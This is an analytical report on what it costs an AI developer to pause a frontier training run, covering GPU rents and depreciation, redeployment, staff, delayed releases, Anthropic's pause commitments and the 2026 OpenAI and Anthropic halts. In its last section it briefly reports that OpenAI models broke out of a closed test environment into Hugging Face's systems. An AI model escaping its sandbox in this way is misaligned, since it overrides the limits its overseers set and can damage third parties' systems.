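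Rare misbehaviour is harder to find. If a model misbehaves in one attempt in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On the assumptions of the worked example, those attempts take about 940 GPU-hours per checkpoint, or 4,700 for all five. The tests also need an environment where the model can misbehave safely, which the developer may still be building.

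Passing every test may not be enough to restart a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Under such a rule, the checkpoint files could be ready within minutes, but people might spend days or weeks deciding whether to use them.

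## The cost of idle computers and staff

A developer goes on paying for its GPUs while people decide whether to restart a run. In a pause of a few weeks, those GPUs usually make up most of the direct cost, which leaves out lost sales and any lead lost to competitors. A simple formula gives the direct cost:

direct cost = GPUs × price per GPU-hour × hours × (1 − share recovered) + staff + restart − electricity saved

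The share of the GPU cost recovered during a pause depends on redeployment, which means giving the paused run's GPUs other useful work. If that work is worth 60% of what the GPU time costs, the share recovered is 0.6 and the developer loses the rest. Who pays each cost depends partly on whether the developer rents or owns its machines.

| Item | If the developer rents | If the developer owns |
|---|---|---|
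| GPU time | It pays the cloud company as usual | It has already paid, and loses the use of the machines |
| Value recovered | It benefits, if the contract allows other uses | It benefits |
| Staff | It pays wages as usual | It pays wages as usual |
| Restart | It pays for GPU time spent on tests and repairs | It loses that GPU time |
| Electricity saved | The cloud company usually benefits, because the rent includes power | It benefits, unless its utility charges a minimum |

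If a developer pauses a run on 100,000 GPUs for two weeks, the pause comes to 33.6 million GPU-hours. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas.

### Pricing an idle GPU by its rent

Published rents vary widely, even for the same chip. NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 chip, is among the cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per hour for completed rentals in mid-October 2026, while providers were advertising a median of $3.53. NVIDIA's newer B300 cost $7.19 per hour in November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. From October, the cloud company Nebius charged $9.50 for a B300 without a long-term contract, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock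 Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports.

Developers that reserve a whole cluster negotiate their own prices and seldom publish them. One price became public when SpaceX, which rents data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic, filed to sell its shares. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* gives the terms as $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, including the processors, storage and networking that go with them. With 730 hours in an average month:

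$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

| Price used | Per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPUs for a day | For two weeks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $92 million | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic's contract with SpaceX | $5.27 | $12.6 million | $177 million | IBTimes UK |
| B300, rental index | $7.19 | $17.3 million | $242 million | The Business Times |
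| B300, list price | $9.50 | $22.8 million | $319 million | Asianet Newsable |

The B300 index is a reasonable choice for a new cluster, though a developer with a large contract would probably pay less. The index is also only one estimate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 in late November, about 50% higher than the index.

The cost of a pause also depends on its date. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in the autumn of 2025, and at that price the same pause would have cost $153 million. Rents rose for most of 2026 but began to fall in the autumn. The Business Times reports that the B300 index dropped 7% within weeks as Asian data centres lost Chinese customers because of new American restrictions and offered their spare capacity in the United States. Liberty Times' *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200*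 (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of the B300's generation by up to 35%.

### Pricing it by its purchase cost

A developer that owns its GPUs pays no rent, so it may prefer to spread their purchase cost over their working lives. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts a B300 "rack" at about $600,000 outside China but doesn't state how many GPUs it holds. If it holds eight, the usual number in a server, each costs $75,000. If it holds 72, as the largest racks do, each costs about $8,300. The lower figure is implausible because IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that collects price guides, gives $25,000 to $31,000 for a single H100.

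Another method gives a similar figure. IntuitionLabs puts the B200, a close relative of the B300, at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. A complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as its GPUs, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI. At that ratio, a B200 server costs $49,000 to $82,000 per GPU. The study adds about 23% for the network that joins the servers, which brings the B300 to roughly $92,000 per GPU, or $9.2 billion for the cluster.

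The cost per hour then depends on how quickly the GPU loses its value. Accountants often spread the price evenly over a fixed number of years. Cottier and colleagues instead assume that a GPU loses value as newer chips offer more calculation for the money, which takes away about 28% of its remaining value each year. For a short period, their method gives:

cost per hour ≈ current value × 0.322 ÷ 8,760

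The 0.322 is slightly higher than 28% because it is the rate of loss at the start, before the value has begun to shrink.

| How the GPU loses value | Cost per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPUs for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over six years | $1.75 | $59 million |
| Evenly over four years | $2.63 | $88 million |
| As in Cottier and colleagues, starting from new | $3.38 | $114 million |

A real purchase may cost more. Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that server makers raised prices by 25% to 30%, and sometimes 45%, months after buyers had signed contracts. The table also leaves out interest. At an assumed 8% a year, borrowing $9.2 billion costs another $28 million over two weeks.

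On the four-year schedule, renting a B300 costs 2.7 times as much as owning one. Cottier and colleagues found that using rental prices made training runs look about twice as expensive on average. Rent also covers the building, cooling, electricity and the cloud company's profit, which explains part of the gap. Scarcity probably explains some of the rest. In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% higher than an even six-year decline would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

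A developer that rents its GPUs can use the contract price, because that is what it pays. The choice is harder for an owner, who could use either the purchase cost or the market rent. The purchase cost puts a value on the part of the machines' life that passed without useful work. The rent measures what the owner could have earned by leasing them out, but only if a customer would have taken 100,000 GPUs at short notice for two weeks.

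Depreciation and lost rent can move in opposite directions. In 2026 even the A100, a chip about six years old, cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year. In such a market GPUs hold their value, so an owner who leaves them idle loses little to depreciation but gives up more rent.

Electricity savings change the result very little. At the same power per GPU as Meta's 150 MW site, 100,000 GPUs would need about 180 MW. If power use fell by 40% when the run stopped, the developer would save about 24,000 megawatt-hours over two weeks. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, that is $1.9 million, or 2% of even the four-year purchase cost. The saving would be smaller if the GPUs were given other work.

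### Contracts that charge for unused machines

Large developers rent much of their capacity under take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 share sale, its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, except after a serious breach that goes uncorrected, and it has to pay even if it doesn't use all the capacity (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). A customer that chooses to stop training is unlikely to have grounds for cancelling.

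Cloud companies have good reasons to insist on these terms, because they may buy GPUs and prepare data centres for a particular customer, often with borrowed money. In July 2026 Nebius borrowed about $775 million, secured partly by its customers' contracted payments. If Nebius let those customers hand machines back whenever they paused, its lenders would lose part of that security. For scale, Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $900.9 billion in total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

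Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is more flexible, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice after an initial period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the terms SpaceX described in June, either side could have left by early November 2026, but by October the companies had amended the agreements and moved the earliest exit to the spring of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had asked for the short term because he wanted to be able to take the capacity back.

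Even a right to cancel on 90 days' notice would not reduce the rent owed during a two-week pause. A developer that gave notice on the first day would still owe rent for 76 days after the pause ended, and would then lose the machines. At the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX once all the capacity arrives, the 90 days would cost about $9.2 billion. Giving notice makes sense only if the developer expects to do without the GPUs permanently or for much longer than three months.

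Customers can hand capacity back when a contract ends. Liberty Times reports that Anthropic did not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 GPUs, a chip slightly newer than the H100. A developer that paused just before a lease ended could give up some of its GPUs and reduce its bill, but it would need to be sure of finding others before the restart.

### Finding other work for the GPUs

If a developer can't return the machines, it can still use them for something else. Most of the computing that developers pay for in research goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI study, estimated the share that went to final runs at three companies:

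| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold stock in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of how much computation each model needed, so the proportion of spending that went to those runs is uncertain. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost, and without it final runs would make up about 12% of the company's spending. Both companies spent the rest on experiments, artificially generated training data, and models they never released.

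A developer with this much other work should have plenty to give its idle GPUs. But these are yearly averages, and a run uses a larger part of the machines while it is in progress. If all of OpenAI's 9.6% had gone into a single run lasting three months, that run would have taken about 38% of the company's research computing during those months. To fill the gap that a pause leaves, the other research would have had to grow by:

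0.38 ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.62, or 62%

Researchers usually have more ideas than GPUs, so other experiments may well be waiting to run. Some of that work will be worth less than the paused run, because the developer chose to do the run first. Small jobs also tend to use GPUs less efficiently. Denain and Wu note that experiments lose time to debugging, failed jobs and gaps between runs.

Running next month's experiments early is a better use of idle GPUs than inventing work for them. It frees machines next month, which the developer can sometimes use to speed up the resumed run. Engineers tune a large run for a certain number of GPUs, so adding more may not help, but the experiments will still have finished early.

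Developers can also use the GPUs to run existing models for customers. Anthropic took over all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026 so that its subscribers could use more, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. A company this short of capacity could quickly put many idle GPUs to use. The income may not cover the rent, however. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during the year while the price customers pay per token of a model's output fell, so an hour of serving customers covered less of the rent.

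#### Renting to someone else

An owner can also rent computers it isn't using to an outside customer, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, writes that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. In its prospectus, SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. The rent probably recovered most of what the machines were worth, but SpaceX also said in the prospectus that it now had to balance its own training needs against its customer's.

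The minimum term was six months, which is too long for a developer that hopes to resume within weeks. Short rentals exist, but a broker would have to find many small customers to fill 100,000 GPUs. Customers also need time to move their data and software, and the developer's contract with its cloud company may not allow it to sublet.

Demand for computing capacity also varies. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, so a developer with spare GPUs would easily have found customers. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that some AI companies had rented too much capacity and were trying to resell it. One broker in that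 article had expected AI companies to rent out their clusters between training runs, much as a paused developer would. The paused developer would be competing with these companies for customers.

#### The example with redeployment

Redeploying the GPUs makes the restart more expensive, because the developer has to take them off the other work to check that they can run the large job again. This is assumed here to take one day, during which the developer loses the value that work was recovering. Engineers can test idle GPUs during the pause without this loss. The table uses the B300 rental price of $7.19 and, in the last column, the purchase cost spread over four years. All amounts are in millions of dollars, rounded.

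| Share of value recovered | Idle GPU time | One-day test | Total at rental price | Total at purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 0 | 242 | 88 |
| Half | 121 | 9 | 129 | 47 |
| 90% | 24 | 16 | 40 | 14 |

At 90% recovery, the test makes up about 40% of the total cost, so a developer that is good at finding other work has the most to gain from a quick restart. A poor restart could cost more than the pause. Reflection's engineers raised effective training time on Beam from 73% to 92%, and a week at the lower rate instead of the higher one would waste $23 million of GPU time at the rental price.

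The 90% case is most realistic when the developer stops one run, knows roughly how long the pause will last, and has other jobs waiting. An emergency stop is less favourable. If staff expect each day to find the fault the next day, the developer may keep the whole cluster ready and recover almost nothing.

Other work may also not be enough to fill the idle machines when a halt covers every workload of one type. Suppose a developer has 400,000 GPUs, with 100,000 on its largest RL run, 100,000 on other RL work and 200,000 on pretraining, data generation and serving customers. If it stops only the largest run, the remaining work has to grow by a third to use the idle GPUs. If it stops all RL because the test environments are unsafe, the remaining work has to double, and many of the experiments that could have used the idle GPUs have stopped too. OpenAI's summer halt was closer to the second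 case.

Several developers pausing together would have a similar problem in the rental market. The loss of some Chinese customers was enough to push B300 rents down 7% in a few weeks. If two or three of the largest developers offered their idle clusters at once, they would probably rent them for much less than the index price.

### Staff time

Staff appear to account for a large share of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues examined four models from 2020 to 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and engineering staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost including pay in company shares, and about a fifth to a third without it.

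Those percentages do not apply to a pause of a much larger cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's entire development cost about $90 million. In the example, 100,000 idle B300s cost nearly that much in two weeks, on the four-year purchase schedule. Developers have enlarged their clusters much faster than their teams, and Cottier and colleagues warn against applying the old percentages to new models.

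The study also estimated pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares and benefits and a plausible range of $210,000 to $690,000. Google listed 941 contributors to Gemini Ultra, many of whom did only a little work on it. If that many people worked full-time on a paused run, their pay would be:

941 × $330,000 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $12 million

Competition for AI researchers has probably raised pay since 2024. If each person cost $1 million a year, the same staff would cost $36 million for two weeks. That is 15% of the bill for a fully idle cluster at the rental price, but nearly as much as the whole bill when the developer recovers 90% of the value.

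The company would have paid most of these wages even if training had continued, so they are not an extra cost of the pause. Only overtime, outside contractors and similar spending count in the formula as additional staff costs. Engineers are also seldom idle during a pause, because they investigate the problem, build safeguards, test checkpoints and move other jobs onto the free GPUs.

The more important staff cost is the work that staff would otherwise have done. If a developer moves 200 engineers to new safeguards for two weeks, its other projects lose 400 engineer-weeks of work. At the 2024 median, wages for that time come to $2.5 million. The developer presumably values the lost work at more than the wages, or it wouldn't have hired the engineers. But it would have needed to do some of the safeguard work anyway, and the pause only changes the order of that work. Counting all of it as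 a cost of the pause would overstate the cost.

Moving staff to work on safeguards can also affect how much of the GPUs' value the developer recovers, because the engineers who know how to prepare experiments for 100,000 GPUs may be busy. A developer that prepares a list of ready-to-run jobs before any pause would avoid some of this conflict.

### The bill beside a year's spending

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae, or about $62 million a day. That figure probably includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. At this rate, the example's $242 million is about four days of spending, or 1.1% of a year's. The cost falls to 0.6% if half the value is recovered and to about 0.2% if 90% is. These percentages will shrink as spending grows. Anthropic expects the SpaceX contracts alone to cost about $100 million a day once all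 the capacity is available.

The same pause is a much larger share of the cost of the run it interrupts. Suppose the run needed 90 days on its 100,000 GPUs, which would cost about $1.55 billion at the rental price. Two fully idle weeks would add 16% to that. The same pause could therefore be reported as costing 16% of a run or 1% of the company's computing.

For a developer whose cluster size or rental price is secret, the share of research spending still gives a rough estimate:

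added research cost ≈ share spent on the run × length of the pause ÷ length of the run

Denain and Wu put the share of OpenAI's 2024 spending that went to final runs at 9.6%. If all of that went into one 90-day run, a two-week pause with nothing recovered would have added 9.6% × 14 ÷ 90, or 1.5%, which is about $75 million out of $5 billion. For MiniMax, which put 22.6% into final runs, the same calculation gives 3.5%, or $5 million.

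## The cost of a later finish

Idle GPUs cost a developer money from the first hour of a pause. A late release also costs money, but a pause in training doesn't always delay the release.

### When a pause delays a release

A model is not ready to sell when its training ends. The developer still has to test it for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, while other teams prepare the products that will use it and the computers that will run it for customers. The release waits for whichever chain of work finishes last. Project managers call that chain the critical path, and they call the spare time in any other chain its slack. A pause in training uses up the slack first:

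delay to the release = length of the pause − slack in the training chain

If the slack is longer than the pause, the delay is zero.

Suppose a run needs 40 more days of training and then 30 days of safety testing, and the products will be ready on day 73. Training and testing finish on day 70, so they have three days of slack. A 14-day pause, including the restart, would delay the release by 11 days.

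| Case | Testing finished | Products ready | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | day 70 | day 73 | day 73 | – |
| 14-day pause | day 84 | day 73 | day 84 | 11 days |
| 14-day pause, with 5 days of the testing work done during it | day 79 | day 73 | day 79 | 6 days |
| 14-day pause, but products not ready until day 90 | day 84 | day 90 | day 90 | none |

The third case depends on how much testing engineers can do on a half-trained model. They can write and rehearse the tests, but the results may not hold for the finished model. Anthropic (2023) made this point in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic also planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It set the warning level low enough to leave a sixfold margin,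 so that training could continue while the tests ran.

Safeguards that staff build during the pause can shorten the wait in the same way. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its summer halt.

Sometimes the delay is longer than the pause. If the safety testers have promised to start on another model on day 75, the paused model may have to wait until they finish. Even when the release stays on schedule, the next run may start late because it needs GPUs that are now busy for two weeks longer.

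### Two ways to price the delay

If a new model adds $10 million a day to what its developer earns, and its release slips by 11 days, the cost of the delay depends on what ends the model's time on sale.

If it ends on a fixed date, such as the day a rival releases something better, the developer loses 11 days of added sales for good:

11 × $10 million = $110 million

That is less than half the cost of two fully idle weeks in the B300 example, but nearly three times the cost when the developer recovers 90% of the GPUs' value. It also measures sales, not profit. If the GPUs needed to run the model for customers use up half the income, the lost profit is $55 million.

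Sales on the 11 lost days may be higher or lower than average. If customers take months to adopt a model, a late release loses days at the end of the growth period, when daily sales are highest. If sales peak at launch and then fade, it loses the days with the lowest sales. Customers who move to a rival during the wait may also stay there, and that loss could continue for years.

In the other case the whole schedule moves. The developer's own next model replaces this one, and it is also 11 days late. If a model normally sells for 180 days, this one still gets all 180 and earns the same $1.8 billion, only later. The cost is what the developer could have earned on the money in the meantime. At an assumed 10% a year:

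$1.8 billion × 10% × 11 ÷ 365 ≈ $5.4 million

This is about a twentieth of the loss in the first case, but it covers only one model, and later models start late too. If ten such models follow one another, the developer goes without 11 days of income now and gets it back about five years later, when it is worth nearly 40% less, so the cost is a little over $40 million. The longer the schedule stays behind, the closer the cost comes to the full $110 million. A fast-growing company would lose more, because each late model delays more income.

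Neither calculation includes the model's value inside the company. Developers use their own models for research, so finishing one late may also delay the next one.

### How long a model stays in front

The first case needs a date on which rivals catch up. Epoch AI publishes some of the best evidence on this through its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. An 11-day delay would take up 22% of that:

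11 ÷ 49 ≈ 0.22

Customers keep using models that are no longer the best, so the model would lose less than 22% of its sales. If it sells for 180 days, an 11-day delay is about 6% of that time.

The count also includes cases where a developer overtook its own model. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and the company's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 seven weeks later. A developer can therefore stay in the lead longer than any one of its models.

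The leading models' scores are often too close to show which model is best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, and the uncertainty ranges for both that score and GPT-5.5 Pro's run from about 158 to about 170. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 11 days of progress is worth about 0.4 points. An 11-day delay could change which model ranks first, but few customers would notice so small a difference in quality.

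A model that leads an index does not necessarily earn revenue. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index has the same limitations as the tests behind it, and those tests don't measure price or availability. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in 2025, cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers. Meta's Muse Spark scored within a point of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but most developers still could not use it nearly two months after its release, as 鲍 reports in *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎*.

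### How late large models already run

Large models are often late for reasons unrelated to a safety pause. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI developed under the name Orion, is one example. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had expected the model by the middle of 2024. OpenAI had completed at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and each time new problems appeared and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. The model came out on 27 February 2025, about eight months after Microsoft had expected it. This is only a rough measure of the delay, since Microsoft's expectation may not have matched OpenAI's own plan.

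OpenAI's engineers discussed the training in a podcast that April. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary with quotations, reports that they started preparing about a year before the run. They still started it with unresolved problems, as they almost always do, because fixing everything first would have delayed it unreasonably. Failure rates were high early in the run because the hardware was new.

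According to the conversation quoted in the web notes *GPT-4.5*, no single cluster had enough GPUs, so the engineers had to train across several. One bug crashed the run only once every hundred or every thousand steps, which made it easy to dismiss. The engineers traced it to a simple addition function in PyTorch, and fixing it also resolved several faults that had seemed unrelated. During the run, the expected finish on the team's status tracker moved from about two years away to "something tangible".

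When an estimate can move that far, nobody can say exactly which release date a two-week pause has delayed. The date is firmer towards the end of a run, and the cost of missing it is easier to calculate.

Meta postponed a model called Behemoth in 2025 because engineers could not improve it enough, and never released it. In March 2026, it delayed its next model, Avocado, from mid-March to May at the earliest. Avocado had trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Meta's 'Avocado' AI Model Delayed After Falling Short Of Rivals* that experts consider such delays common.

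Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and had planned to open it to outside developers at the same time. Bugs and missing infrastructure delayed developer access to May, and it then slipped to June. Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026) reported that the company still had no launch date on 2 June, though a spokesperson said the next day that the launch would happen that month.

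| Project | Expected | Outcome | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | mid-2024, by Microsoft | Released in February 2025 | New problems in each large run, weak results |
| Behemoth (Meta) | 2025 | Never released | Too little improvement |
| Avocado (Meta) | mid-March 2026 | Moved to May or later | Trailed rivals in tests |
| Muse Spark for developers (Meta) | April 2026 | Moved to May, then June | Bugs, missing infrastructure |

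These delays are probably longer than usual, since journalists have little reason to report a model that is ten days late. A safety pause would add to such delays unless it overlapped with one. Meta gave up at least two months of sales rather than release Avocado while it trailed its rivals, so it presumably expected the improvement to be worth more than the lost time. A developer that pauses for safety makes a similar trade, although the benefit is harder to see in its sales figures.

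### Pausing alone and pausing together

The $110 million loss assumes that rivals keep to their own schedules, as does 80,000 Hours' estimate that a month's pause would put OpenAI's competitors about a month ahead. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, the trade outlet PYMNTS raised the concern about rivals in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

If every serious rival paused for the same period, a rival's better model would also come out later. Each developer's cost for one model would then fall from the first case's $110 million towards the second case's figure of around $5 million. Developers would still bear the cost of idle GPUs.

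An agreement that leaves some developers out gives a result in between. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the model that ends this one's time on sale comes from a developer outside the agreement. The expected cost is:

0.25 × $110 million + 0.75 × $5.4 million ≈ $32 million

The length of the pause also matters. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If the leading closed developers all stopped for two weeks, they would keep most of that lead. A six-month stop could erase it, unless the makers of open models slowed down too. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories learn from American releases, so they might slow down somewhat.

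Even if everyone joined and no rival gained anything, a pause as long as the ten-year stop that academics proposed in October 2026 would be expensive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, income that arrives ten years late is worth about 61% less, so a model that would have earned $1.8 billion would lose about $1.1 billion of its value. This calculation leaves out the dangers of the technology, on which the academics base their case for a stop.

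### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy planned for the cost of a pause. The company promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause in training or a long wait before a release. Its partners would keep access to existing models, which would go on earning money, so Anthropic would lose only the added sales from the new model. The policy did not specify how much money to set aside or how long a pause it should cover.

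The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the policy widened the exception to let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. They conclude that the promise was always conditional, although many people read it as binding.

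In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The new list of governance commitments includes nothing about financing a pause.

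Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead. A delay harms a developer least in these situations, because one with a long lead can lose a few weeks and stay in front, and one whose rivals are equally careful is less likely to lose customers to a company that skipped the same precautions.

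Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also allowed for pauses in other cases, a change the company described as mostly a clarification. The July version states that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither situation applies, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A costly pause would have been a credible sign that the company took a danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They also fear other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave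 Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive grows with the cost of pausing, so lowering the cost in advance, as the 2023 promise about finances was meant to do, would also make the company's risk assessments easier to trust.

Anthropic now recommends safety standards for the whole industry in place of a promise to act alone. It would like independent bodies to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It would also like countries to keep their rules consistent with each other. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation, though they accept that the political climate makes that difficult.

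A joint slowdown also depends on developers knowing what their rivals are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of its two situations applies. A developer that can't confirm its rivals have stopped has to budget for the larger loss of pausing alone.

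## What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI halted part of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic halted some of its RL for several weeks in the summer. Both companies said what they had stopped and roughly for how long, but not what it cost. OpenAI also published one measurement of how it reallocated its GPUs when it restricted a model. These facts are enough to roughly estimate the direct cost of OpenAI's two pauses.

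The table compares the three cases. Most of the facts come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), and press reports that quote OpenAI's later statements.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, autumn | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release, and certain larger RL runs | One run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models |
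| How long | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the large run | 11 days by OpenAI's count | "Several weeks" |
| What kept running | Smaller runs, other research, product work | Presumably work on less capable models | Presumably lower-risk RL |
| What resumed | RL, in stages | RL and internal use, on 1 October | Most RL |
| What did not | Some small experimental runs, as of 1 September | The affected run | Some high-risk environments, as of 31 August |
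| Cost stated | "great cost and delays", no sum | None | None |

### OpenAI's summer halt

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service that ran isolated programs for its training on 20 July. It then restored the service with much stricter limits. The two-week pause in RL took place sometime in the following month. Fortune called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

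OpenAI has not said when the pause began. It was a response to the break-in, so it probably began on 20 July or later. OpenAI was describing it as finished by 18 August, so it began by 4 August. An early start seems more likely. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPU time in RL experiments on Astra and its close relatives went to testing the new safety and security measures, which suggests that ordinary RL on those models had largely stopped.

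The cost of holding back OpenAI's large run depends partly on when the hold began. OpenAI let the run go ahead on 28 August. If the hold began with the two-week pause, it lasted between 24 and 39 days, so the run waited 10 to 25 days after the pause officially ended.

Other work resumed gradually. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, so research on new abilities was probably delayed longest. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet resumed.

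#### What the GPUs did instead

On 7 August, early tests suggested that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to RL on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

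These percentages also show how large the two groups were. If Astra-class models had A GPUs beforehand and the other models had B:

0.85 × 0.592 × A ≈ 0.172 × B, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs in the work that OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The 85% is the only redeployment figure either company gave, and it is probably too high for the two-week pause. In August OpenAI restricted one group of models, and researchers could move their GPUs to the others. The July shutdown affected every run that depended on the service, and OpenAI described "a sharp decline in RL training compute" without reporting a rise elsewhere. Some of those GPUs may have gone to pretraining or to serving customers.

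The 85% also counts GPUs, but the formula for the cost of a pause uses the value of the work those GPUs did. Researchers who switch to an older model at short notice may learn less per GPU-hour than they would have from Astra.

#### The stated cost

OpenAI gave no figure for its "great cost and delays to frontier research", which included the halt and several weeks of engineering on the new security standards.

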